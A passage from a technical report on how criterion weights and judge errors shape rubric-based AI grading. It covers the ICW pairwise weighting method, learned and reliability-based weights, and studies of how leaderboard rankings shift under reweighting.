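A leads by 6 to 5 on the written points, but B leads by 4.5 to 3.9 on the effective weights. The judge gives correctness about 3.3 points instead of 5, relative to the other criteria, which is below the 4 points at which A and B tie. A real judge might well err in this direction, because it is easier to see whether an answer has a source than whether it is right. Repeated grading would help only if the judge's mistakes varied between runs.

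### When unequal gains help and when they hurt

Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' scores into three parts. They weight all criteria equally and take the response that truly meets more of them to be the better one. With K criteria and an average gain of G,

difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is G times the better response's lead in criteria met, divided by K. The difference would equal the base signal if every criterion had the average gain and the judge's scores had no residuals. The gain imbalance is the sum of gain minus G over the criteria that only the better response meets, minus the same sum over the criteria that only the other response meets, all divided by K. The residual part is the rest of the difference.

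For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 33, 15 and 12, which average 20. The better response meets the second and third criteria, and its rival meets only the first. Leaving out residuals,

base signal = 20 × (2 − 1) / 3 = 6.7

gain imbalance = [(15 − 20) + (12 − 20) − (33 − 20)] / 3 = −8.7

The difference is −2.0, so the rival wins, even though the judge gave exactly its usual scores. If the better response had met the first two criteria and its rival only the third, the imbalance would have been +5.3 and the better response would have won by 12.

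To see how often this matters, Fan and colleagues used two datasets that label whether each response truly meets each criterion. PointRubric comes with these labels. RubricHub-6 has six responses to each prompt and 16 criteria, and its labels come from a model's review. The table shows the share of pairs that the raw scores ranked correctly.

| Judge and dataset | Imbalance favours the better response | Imbalance favours its rival |
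|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

In the first row, the percentages correspond to 6 errors among 598 pairs and 91 among 671. Some difference between the error rates was inevitable, because the imbalance is one of the three parts that make up the score difference. The experiment measures how large the difference in error rates is, and it is smaller for the stronger judge but still considerable.

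The ground truth here is the number of criteria each answer meets, so it would rank B above A, three to two, even though B is the wrong answer. The percentages therefore measure how well the scores reproduce an equally weighted rubric, and a high percentage doesn't mean the better answer ranked higher.

### Why equal gains lowered accuracy

If unequal gains distort the weights, equalising the gains should reduce the distortion. Fan and colleagues equalised them using the true labels, which a developer would normally lack. They subtracted from each score the criterion's average for responses that don't meet it, then divided by the gain, so that responses that don't meet a criterion average 0 and those that do average 1. They applied this to both the raw scores and the judge's probability of "Yes", and measured how many groups of responses were ranked entirely correctly.

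| Judge and dataset | Raw scores, before and after | Probabilities, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% → 70.26% | 74.58% → 71.70% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% → 12.39% | 13.45% → 12.57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% → 79.14% | 85.13% → 82.49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% → 21.95% | 36.11% → 30.62% |

Accuracy fell in every case. Fan and colleagues explain that the division enlarges the residuals of the criteria with the smallest gains. Suppose residuals are typically about 6 points on two criteria, one with a gain of 33 and the other with a gain of 12. After the division they are 0.18 and 0.5, so the judge's errors on the criterion it can barely assess have almost three times as much influence as its errors on the one it assesses well. Before the division, the large gain gave more influence to the criterion the judge assessed more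 reliably.

The procedure probably accounts for part of the drop in the raw scores. If all the responses in a group meet a criterion, or none do, there is no gain to divide by, and Fan and colleagues left that criterion's scores unchanged. These raw scores can differ by several points, while the rescaled ones have a typical gap of 1, so noise on a criterion that shouldn't affect the order can outweigh the differences on the other criteria. At least one such criterion occurs in 444 of the 565 groups in RubricHub-6. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so this problem affects them less, and their smaller drops of 0.9 to 5.5 points are better evidence for the explanation.

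A developer who equalises the gains makes the written weights hold on average, but also gives the judge's mistakes more influence. Unequal gains suppress some of those mistakes but reward whatever the judge recognises easily, which may not be what the rubric's author cares about. Fan and colleagues' remedy is to leave the gains unequal and clip extreme scores, so that no single criterion can move the total too far.

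### What reweighting can test

National indices showed a similar gap between stated and actual influence long before rubric-guided judges existed. In 2013 Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured how much of the variation in each index a single component could account for, and this often differed greatly from the component's stated importance. Sometimes, because the components were correlated, no set of weights could give them their stated importance.

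Their measure depends on the options being compared, so a criterion's influence may not match its points even when the judge is perfect. If 95% of responses are correct and half give a source, the 5 points for correctness produce a standard deviation of 1.09 points in the scores, and the 2 points for a source produce 1.00. The two criteria contribute almost equally to the spread of scores, though in any one pair of responses correctness is still worth two and a half times as much as a source. Reward gain, by contrast, also changes that ratio.

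Recomputing totals from stored verdicts with new point values tests only the scoring formula. It can't show that the judge failed to separate two criteria, that a different layout would have changed the verdicts, or that grading errors have reduced the weight of correctness by two fifths. Measuring reward gains requires responses whose true verdicts are known.

A holistic judge gives no per-criterion verdicts to reweight, so the only way to test its response to the weights is to change them in the prompt and have it grade again. If correctness drops to 1 point and the source rises to 5, B should beat A by 8 to 2. If the judge still puts A first, it is not applying the written points. A switch to B may mean that it is following them or only reacting to the altered prompt, so the experimenter also needs to shuffle the criteria without changing any points and see how often that alone reverses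 the ranking.

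## Where should the weights come from, and how much do they matter?

Even a judge that follows its weights faithfully needs sensible weights. These can come from an expert, a language model, past preferences or a measure of the judge's reliability, or every criterion can get the same weight. All of these methods produce weights for the same weighted sum, but what the weights mean depends on the method.

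| Source of the weights | What it means if one criterion has twice the weight of another |
|---|---|
| Expert points | An expert thinks meeting it deserves twice the credit |
| Equal weights | This can't happen unless the list contains a criterion twice |
| A language model, asked directly | The model gave it twice the number |
| Pairwise comparison | It did better in comparisons of importance, and a preset ratio converted that into a factor of two |
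| Learned from preferences | A given difference in its score has twice the effect on the predicted preference |
| Reliability | The judge's verdict on it ranks twice as high on a scale of trustworthiness |

Only the first row defines the number in the way a weighted sum requires. The points experts assign follow importance loosely. Aich and colleagues compared the points in 48 expert-written rubrics with their simulated panel's votes on which criteria were essential. The average rank correlation was 0.195, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They also calculated that a response keeps 95% of the score on average if, among the criteria most of the panel called essential, it fails the one worth the fewest points and meets everything else. This is hard to avoid in long rubrics, since each of 20 equal criteria is worth only 5%.

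### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

A language model that assigns points to criteria directly has to weigh the whole list at once. With Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, the model only chooses the more important of two criteria at a time. ICW then calculates the weights from these choices, using the eigenvector method Saaty developed for human judgments.

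The model is given the user's prompt and the full rubric but no responses. Its instructions define a criterion's importance as the credit a response should lose for failing it. Criteria the prompt explicitly requires rank above those about general quality, and duplicate criteria rank below specific requirements. The model can also answer that neither criterion matters more.

To counter order effects, ICW compares each pair of criteria twice, with the order swapped, and accepts a preference only if both answers agree. Otherwise, it treats the two criteria as equally important. This takes 20 questions for a rubric with five criteria and 132 for one with twelve. ICW reuses the answers for every response to the same prompt.

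Next, ICW turns every accepted preference into the same ratio, α. If α is 2, the more important criterion gets a 2 in the comparison matrix, the less important one gets ½, and equals get 1. Suppose the model ranks correctness first, source and caveat equal second, and structure and tone equal last:

| | Correctness | Source | Caveat | Structure | Tone | **Weight** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **0.33** |
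| Source | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **0.21** |
| Caveat | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **0.21** |
| Structure | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | **0.12** |
| Tone | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | **0.12** |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which satisfies

λwᵢ = aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₙwₙ

where aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and λ is the largest eigenvalue. A criterion therefore gains more from beating a heavily weighted criterion than from beating a light one. Correctness gets about 1.55 times the weight of the source here, not twice, because no weights can reproduce every ratio in the table. If correctness were worth twice the source and the source twice the structure, correctness would have to be worth four times the structure, but the matrix says two.

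The last step is a consistency check. With perfectly consistent answers, λ equals the number of criteria, K, and any inconsistency makes it larger. The consistency ratio is (λ − K)/(K − 1) divided by the average value of the same expression for random matrices of the same size. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, this time given its earlier answers and reasons. ICW keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. Yang and colleagues allowed one round of revision.

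When α is small, the check separates contradictions from the harmless inconsistency of using one ratio throughout. Take three criteria and α = 2. If the model ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, the consistency ratio is 0.43. If it ranks them in a clear order, the ratio is 0.05. The harmless inconsistency grows with α, however. For the five-criterion matrix above, which contains no contradiction, the ratio exceeds the conventional limit of 0.10 once α is above about 5. The procedure would then ask the model to reconsider a coherent ranking, and would favor a revision with fewer levels of importance.

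### What the comparisons add

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of response pairs, where the preferred response in each pair was known. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts, so only the weights differed. A tie counted as half correct. The table compares ICW with equal weights, direct weighting by a language model, the importance labels from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the whitening weights of Shen and colleagues.

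| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Labels | Whitening | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

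ICW beats equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, or 2.6 on average. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is a relative gain, from 0.720 to 0.762 on the last benchmark. ICW beats whitening, which ignores importance, by about one point on average.

Direct weighting did worse than equal weights on both chat benchmarks. Coarse labels such as "essential" and "optional" did better than freely chosen numbers on five of the six benchmarks, which suggests that models can sort criteria into rough classes more reliably than they can assign them numeric weights.

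Asking about each pair of criteria separately seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues had the model compare all the pairs in one query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, just below the accuracy with equal weights. MAPLE, which also has models compare criteria in pairs, scored 0.760 on JudgeBench, so pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee a gain. Revision made no difference on JudgeBench but raised accuracy on the hard chat set from 0.804 to 0.818.

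Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. This tuning gave ICW an advantage over equal weights, which have nothing to tune, and it makes ICW's leads of 0.002 over the next-best method on ResearchQA and the hard chat set unconvincing. The lead over equal weights looks more reliable. It held on all six benchmarks with each of five weighting models. When five models were tested as the source of the verdicts, it held in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was ResearchQA with verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini, where ICW scored 0.580 and equal weights 0.583.

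Some of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than from capturing the importance of each criterion. Equal weights and yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and unequal weights break them. If a fifth of all pairs tie, each tie counts as half correct, and the new weights break 60% of the ties correctly, accuracy rises by two points even if no other pair changes. This helps anyone who needs a strict ranking, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the weights reflect importance.

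ICW also depends on the weighting model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be able to judge importance in a specialised field such as medicine, and suggest adding comparisons from experts.

### Where does the ratio come from?

In ICW, the designer rather than the model decides how much more important one criterion is than another, by choosing α. Mazurek and Calvo show that this choice can change even the order of the weights.

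Mazurek and Calvo take their example from a NASA manual on the planned lunar station Gateway. Astronauts compared 20 features of a habitat in pairs and marked which was more important or whether the two were equal. Under the manual's method, analysts score a preference as 2 and a tie as 1, then apply AHP. Mazurek and Calvo took the first six features and tried other scores for a preference. With a score of 2, trash removal gets a weight of 0.163 and a room table 0.162. With a score of 6, the table gets 0.147 and trash removal 0.137. Their order reverses at a score between 3 and 4, even though the astronauts' answers stay the same. At the manual's score of 2, the matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.08, so it passes the usual check.

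The geometric mean method avoids this reversal. It makes a criterion's weight proportional to the K-th root of the product of the entries in its row. When every preference has the same ratio, that product is α raised to the number of the criterion's wins minus its losses, so the order of the weights depends only on that difference. Trash removal and the table each have two wins and two losses, so they tie at every ratio. Mazurek and Calvo prove that the order also stays the same for matrices with several different ratios, provided all the ratios are raised to the same power.

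Applying this to language models is an inference, because Mazurek and Calvo studied human judgments, but ICW follows the same steps: it converts ordinal answers using one fixed ratio, then computes the eigenvector. Yang and colleagues partly address the concern by proving that if the judgments are transitive, meaning that they fit some ranking with ties allowed, the eigenvector preserves that ranking for any α above 1. This holds because a more important criterion's entry is at least as large as a less important one's in every column, and larger in at least one.

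The astronauts' answers were not transitive. They put the table above trash removal and an additional toilet compartment above the table, but they rated the toilet compartment equal to trash removal. ICW can produce the same pattern because it records a tie whenever the model's answer depends on the order of presentation, and these ties may not be consistent with any ranking. Its check doesn't require transitivity, and after one revision it uses whatever matrix it has.

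A larger difficulty is that the order of the criteria doesn't determine the order of the responses, even when the judgments are transitive. In the five-criterion matrix, response A meets correctness and structure, while response B meets source, caveat and tone. At α = 2, B wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though it is the wrong answer. The two tie at an α of about 2.9, and at α = 3, A wins by 0.503 to 0.497. Using geometric means would only move the tie to about 3.2. Response C, which meets correctness, source and structure, beats B at every ratio because correctness always outweighs the caveat.

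So the exchange rate that decides between A and B comes from a setting that isn't given to the model. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy stays about level once α reaches 2, and that every ratio they tested from 2 up beats whitening on average over four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need a finely tuned ratio to work on average. It is weaker evidence about single pairs, since changing α could correct some and spoil as many others.

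### Weights learned from preferences

If people have already said which responses they prefer, a developer can look for the weights that best reproduce their choices. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A judge scores both responses in each of 1,000 pairs from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Let dₖ be the first response's lead on criterion k. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients β for which

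log-odds that people prefer the first response = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

comes closest to the recorded choices, with a penalty on large coefficients. The procedure checks accuracy on pairs left out of the fit.

A coefficient measures how much a one-point lead on a criterion shifts the prediction when the other leads stay the same. It depends on more than the criterion's importance. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, its correctness scores won't predict preferences, and correctness will get a small coefficient however much people care about it. If two criteria overlap, the regression may split their joint influence between them according to chance features of the sample.

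Learned weights also depend on the data they were fitted to. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits weights to 87 attributes of responses, verbosity is associated with preferred responses in one dataset, Nectar, and with rejected ones in another, PPE Best-of-K. Fitted weights also differ between two judges from the same family. Gemma-4-31B puts more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B puts more on empathy than on correctness. Copying such weights into a rubric would reproduce a preference that the rubric's author might reject. A negative weight on a criterion the author considers a merit would also break the guarantee that a dominant response wins.

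Fan and colleagues compared equal, official and learned weights on PointRubric's test set. The official weights are 3 for a "hard" criterion and 1 for a "soft" one. For the learned weights, a small network trained on labeled examples computes one positive weight per criterion from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. The table shows the percentage of response groups ranked entirely correctly under five ways of treating the scores.

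| Judge and treatment of scores | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| Mistral-7B, yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| Mistral-7B, probability | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 |
| Mistral-7B, pairwise wins | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 |
| Mistral-7B, clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes or no | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
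| Qwen3.6-27B, probability | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, pairwise wins | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, clipped | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

Official weights did better than equal weights in four of the ten rows, worse in four and the same in two. This is surprising because the correct order in this test comes from the official totals, which apply the same weights of 3 and 1 to the true verdicts. A perfect judge using the official weights would have scored 100%. Fan and colleagues attribute the mixed result to unequal reward gains.

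The differences are small, though. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 521 groups, so each of the four losses amounts to between two and five groups. The two largest gains from official weights, 1.3 and 1.7 points, came with yes-or-no verdicts, the format most rubrics use. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, since a tied pair counts as an error here if one response should have ranked higher.

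Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of ten comparisons and 0.19 points worse in the other. Unlike official weights, they can compensate for the judge's scoring tendencies. But they need labeled data, and Fan and colleagues warn that they easily overfit.

### Weights for reliability

A weight can also express how much to trust a verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets such weights using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with earlier cases whose correct answers are known. The paper shares several authors with the one on ICW, so the two aren't independent.

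The judge grades each criterion six times, with six differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. The majority decides the verdict, and the share of "met" votes shows how firm it is. Beforehand, the judge does the same for about 2,000 criterion verdicts with known answers. For each of these, the method records the distance between the share of "met" votes and the truth, which is 1 for met and 0 for not met. A new verdict's distance is measured from the majority's answer, since nobody knows the truth. Its weight, before the weights for a response are rescaled to sum to 1, is

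(1 + calibration verdicts with at least this distance) / (1 + all calibration verdicts)

A unanimous verdict has a distance of zero, so its weight is always 1. A four-to-two vote has a distance of one third, and its weight is about 0.1 if 10% of the calibration verdicts were at least that far from the truth.

Under some assumptions about how the calibration cases resemble the new one, the method guarantees at most a 10% chance that a verdict is both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less. It doesn't similarly limit how often wrong verdicts get high weights, and if a judge makes the same mistake under all six wordings, its verdict gets full weight.

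Across three judges and five benchmarks, these weights raised accuracy over equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 points. The largest gain was on the precise-instructions set with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, from 0.625 to 0.759. Part of that gain came from better verdicts, because majority voting with equal weights reached 0.682. The gains are often bigger than ICW's, but the two papers used different judges, so comparing the gains doesn't show whether importance or reliability matters more.

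The formula does not include importance. If the judge splits four to two on correctness and is unanimous on tone, tone gets ten times the weight. An author could multiply this weight by a separate importance weight, which would favor correctness for its importance while still discounting a split verdict.

Reliability weights also differ from response to response, so a response can lose to one it dominates. Suppose a rubric has three criteria. The first response clearly meets two and clearly fails the third, so all three weights are 1 and it scores 2/3 (0.67). The second clearly meets only the first criterion and fails the other two by votes of four to two. Its weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so it scores 1/1.2 (0.83). The second response wins, although the first does at least as well on every criterion and better on one. The tests for stable pairs don't apply either, because they assume that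 both responses are scored with the same weights.

### How much is at stake

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found little to gain from changing the scoring rule. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they combined the scores. Their baseline used importance scores from 1 to 5 that a language model assigned, and it picked the preferred response in 73.2% of pairs with one judge and 73.0% with another. Whitening changed these figures by −1.0 and +0.3 points. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy and combining the scores level by level changed them by −0.6 and −1.7 points.

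This conflicts less with the ICW results than it seems to. Qian and colleagues didn't test equal weights, so they show only that one reasonable set of unequal weights did about as well as another. Yang and colleagues found the same on RubricBench, where direct weighting scored 0.778 and whitening 0.780. Training results also suggest that weights have modest effects. *RUBAS* (2026) reports similar performance whether weights are generated for each task or one fixed set is used, and Gunjal and colleagues saw little change when they left out importance labels.

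The judge and the rubric affect accuracy far more than the weights do. With equal weights on JudgeBench, Yang and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.589 using GPT-4.1-mini for the verdicts and 0.802 using Gemini-3.5-Flash. With equal weights on RubricBench, Pan and colleagues got 0.791 from human-written criteria and 0.538 from criteria written by a language model, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their reliability weights raised the 0.538 only to 0.551. A developer with a weak judge or poor criteria should fix those before adjusting the weights.

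Accuracy can change only slightly even when many pairs reverse order. ICW's gain of 2.4 points on RubricBench is a net figure. Leaving ties aside, the new weights could have corrected 24 pairs in every thousand and made none wrong, or corrected 100 and made 76 wrong, for a total of 176 reversals.

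## How often do rankings reverse in practice?

Several research teams have recomputed AI leaderboards under different weights. Leaderboards that average rubric scores over a hundred tasks or more barely change. The order is more likely to change when a contest combines a few coarse scores, or when thousands of models compete for first place. These tests rank models or teams by their average scores, so they are only indirect evidence of how often new weights would reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

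### Counting reversed pairs

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Nine models form 36 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of 34/36, or 0.944. A tau of 0.61 means that almost one pair in five has changed order.

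Tau gives a swap at the top of the table the same weight as a swap at the bottom, and it does not measure the gaps between scores. Researchers therefore often report separately whether the leader changed.

### Rubric leaderboards that barely move

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet. Each task has its own rubric, with 150 yes-or-no criteria on average. A criterion is worth 1 point if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical.

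They first recomputed the scores on other point scales. Changing the points to 1, 2, 4 and 6, or to 1, 9, 25 and 100, did not change the ranking, but equal points reversed one pair. They then tripled the weight of each of the six categories of criteria in turn. Tripling technical correctness or internal consistency changed nothing, while tripling any of the other four swapped the models in third and fourth place, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two averaged 53.6% and 53.2% under the original points.

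GPT-5.4 came first every time, although Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores on client readiness and on risk and compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 would win if either category had all the weight, but tripling a category's weight falls far short of that.

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on 800 financial questions that require calls to outside tools. All the questions share nine equally weighted metrics, which work like a short rubric with graded criteria. A program computes three of them, and a judge model rates the other six from 1 to 5. Dropping one metric at a time left the ranking unchanged in five cases and reversed one of the 78 model pairs in each of the other four (tau = 0.974). Giving the three computed metrics as much total weight as the six judged ones also reversed one pair, as did replacing the mean with the median.

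Cao and colleagues divide the judge's ratings by 5, which reduces the influence of the judged metrics. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would give each judged metric a quarter more influence, but doing this with the published averages also leaves all 13 models in the same order.

Part of the reason is that the models' scores are far apart. Qwen-3.5-9B, in last place, has perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding duplicate calls because it makes so few useful calls. Those two metrics now have 22% of the weight and would need about 56% to lift it out of last place.

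ReFigBench, the benchmark in which agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, has five criteria worth 100 points in total. Fan and colleagues recomputed its ranking of ten combinations of model, coding tool and workflow under twelve sets of weights, including the original. Nine of the sets varied the points for editability from 0 to 40 and kept the other criteria in proportion to one another. The four combinations that used GPT-5.5 took the top four places under every set of weights, though their order sometimes changed.

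They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which never fell below 0.95. Spearman's is based on how many places each entry moves, so that figure isn't comparable with the taus above. With editability at either 0 or 40 points, three of the 45 pairs reverse order when calculated from the published component scores, for a tau of 0.87. At 40 points, the leader also changes.

The teams that built the benchmarks ran all three tests and chose which alternatives to try. Still, the alternatives include equal weights and some large changes, and the reversals mostly involve entries with close scores.

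### When first place depends on the weights

A contest for AI agents doing industrial maintenance tasks was much less stable. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, examined its final ranking of 11 teams. The final score combines two tracks, with a weight of 0.4 on planning and 0.6 on execution. Within each track,

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

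The public and hidden scores come from separate sets of 11 tasks, and t-match measures semantic similarity. The combined score is still a weighted sum, though of whole test scores rather than rubric criteria.

The public and hidden scores run from 0 to 100, while t-match runs from 0 to 1. Its nominal 10% share therefore adds at most a tenth of a point. Putting it on the same scale as the others gives first place to the runner-up, a team called WaterLevel. So does giving the two tracks equal weight. The official winner, Smart Maintenance Crew, led WaterLevel by 2.725 points on execution and trailed by 3.521 on planning, so it stays ahead only if execution has more than

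3.521 / (2.725 + 3.521) = 56.4%

of the weight. The organisers had chosen 60%.

Patel and colleagues then tried 80 combinations, varying the execution weight from 0 to 1 and multiplying t-match by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner came first in 44% of them. The average tau was 0.61, or about 11 reversed pairs out of 55, and the scale of t-match mattered more than the track weights. Some combinations are extreme. For example, if planning has zero weight and t-match keeps its original scale, the team in ninth place wins. The 44% figure therefore probably overstates the doubt about the winner. But equal track weights and a common scale are reasonable choices, and either one changes the result.

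The small number of tasks also made the contest's results unstable. Each task is worth about 9 points out of 100 on its own set, so passing one more would have raised a team's final score by 1.1 to 3.3 points, which is more than the winner's margin of 0.227. On the execution track, the teams' public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13, so doing well on one set of tasks didn't predict doing well on the other. Better weights alone couldn't have made the ranking reliable.

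The Open LLM Leaderboard also combines whole benchmarks, averaging six of them for each model. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed its scores for 4,576 models and found that randomly weighting the benchmarks changed the top-ranked model 38% of the time. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

This may seem surprising, because correlated scores should make weights matter less. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, so including both is much like listing a criterion twice. But a correlation across thousands of models need not hold within a smaller group. MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, have a correlation of 0.50 across all the models and −0.64 in a selected group of 188. If two scores have a correlation of r, no combined score can have a correlation above

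√((1 + r) / 2)

with both of them. For r = −0.64 that limit is 0.42, so no choice of weights would produce a ranking of those 188 models that reflects both benchmarks well.

The 38% and the 44% aren't comparable with each other, or with the results of tripling one category. How often a leader changes depends on how far the weights can move.

### Why a stable leaderboard can hide reversed pairs

The researchers recomputed average scores in the three rubric tests but did not report how many pairs of outputs for the same task changed order. A developer would need that number before turning scores into preference labels.

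ReFigBench shows how much an overall rank correlation can hide. For two of the models, the table shows how the average effect of switching from direct coding to a specialised set of tools varies with the points for editability.

| Points for editability | Rank correlation with the original | Effect for MiniMax-M3 | Effect for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | +3.29 | +0.89 |
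| 15 | 0.988 | +1.34 | −0.97 |
| 25 (original) | 1.000 | +0.04 | −2.21 |
| 35 | 0.964 | −1.26 | −3.45 |
| 40 | 0.952 | −1.91 | −4.07 |

Every effect in the table except the +0.04 is statistically significant. Changing the weight on editability by 10 points can therefore make the specialised tools appear to help or harm MiniMax-M3, depending on the direction of the change. The rank correlation stays above 0.96 in both cases.

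Results on single tasks vary far more than averages do. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the specialised tools raised the average score by 3.2 points but produced the better slide on only 535 of the 1,000 figures and the worse one on 405. In BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.6 outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 54% of tasks even though its average score was lower.

Averaging hides reversals on individual figures because changes in opposite directions cancel. The confidence interval for the 3.2-point gain implies that the difference on a single figure has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Suppose new weights shift each difference by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The average over 1,000 figures would typically move by 0.13 points, so the overall order would be unlikely to change. But if the differences are roughly normally distributed, the order would reverse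 on about one figure in ten.

Shifts in the same direction don't cancel. If one model is better at presentation on most tasks, extra weight on presentation helps it on most tasks, and the average moves too. This is probably why tripling a category's weight could swap the rankings of Gemini and Claude Opus.

When a judge compares two responses to a single prompt, there are no other tasks to average out the effect of a weight change. The responses may also differ on only a few criteria, especially if the same model wrote both, so changing one or two weights can be enough to reverse their ranking.

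Many reversals between closely scored responses probably replace one doubtful order with another. Fan and colleagues checked their judge against 2,990 cases in which a person had preferred one of two slides. When the judge's scores were less than 2 points apart, it agreed with the person 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. When they were at least 10 points apart, it agreed 87.0% of the time. A reversal of a wide gap would therefore be more worrying, and it can happen if each response earns many points that the other doesn't.

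### Changing the weights compared with changing the verdicts

Lau and colleagues also tested how the judge's mistakes affect their leaderboard. Bankers graded 1,356 criteria on 13 tasks, and a third banker settled disagreements. The judge matched the final verdicts 88.2% of the time, while the first two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. Lau and colleagues estimated the judge's error rate in each category, then flipped verdicts at those rates in 500 simulations.

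Only the third, fourth and fifth places changed in any of the simulations, and the average tau was 0.995. Gemini and Claude Opus swapped places in 6.8% of the simulations, whereas they had swapped under four of the six category changes. On this leaderboard, the deliberate changes of weight affected the ranking more than random errors did.

The simulation treats each error as independent, which makes a stable ranking more likely. With 150 equally weighted criteria and an 11.8% chance of error on each, the errors would typically move the score for one task by about 2.6 points. Averaged over 100 tasks, that falls to about a quarter of a point. A real judge may repeat a mistake across tasks, for instance by scoring one model's style too highly, and averaging wouldn't remove that error.

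The judge's errors can also change the effective weights. On technical correctness, the judge passed 96.4% of the criteria that the bankers passed and 13.2% of those they failed, a gain of 0.83 in expected reward per point. On instruction following, the figures were 93.5% and 39.6%, a gain of 0.54. An instruction-following criterion therefore has about two thirds of the influence of a technical one with the same points, and multiplying its weight by about 1.5 would correct this. Since tripling that category's weight reversed only one pair of models, the distortion probably has little effect on the leaderboard. It could still affect the comparison of two responses when one is more accurate and the other follows instructions better.

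In FinTrace, replacing the judge changed the ranking slightly more than deleting any single metric. When Cao and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two pairs of models reversed order (tau = 0.949), while no single deletion reversed more than one pair. The three computed metrics don't depend on the judge, so a benchmark that relied entirely on a judge might have changed more.

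Judges also disagree on heavily weighted criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement between judges separately for criteria of different weights, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 across the weights. On BankerToolBench's scale, a wrong verdict on a critical criterion moves the score ten times as far as a wrong verdict on a nice-to-have criterion.

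Errors in a judge's verdicts can decide which of two items ranks higher, even if the weights don't change. When Fan and colleagues had the same judge grade every slide three times, the score for one slide typically varied by 3 to 4 points, while no average over the 1,000 slides moved by more than 0.4. A 2-point lead on one slide could therefore disappear if the judge graded it again.

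## What do reversals do to a model trained on the scores?

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so reversals that cancel out in a leaderboard's averages can still change which response the model learns to prefer. Scattered reversals partly cancel out in training too, because the model learns from thousands of prompts. But a badly chosen criterion weight tends to produce reversals that consistently favour the same kind of response, and these don't cancel out.

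### A reversed pair in preference training

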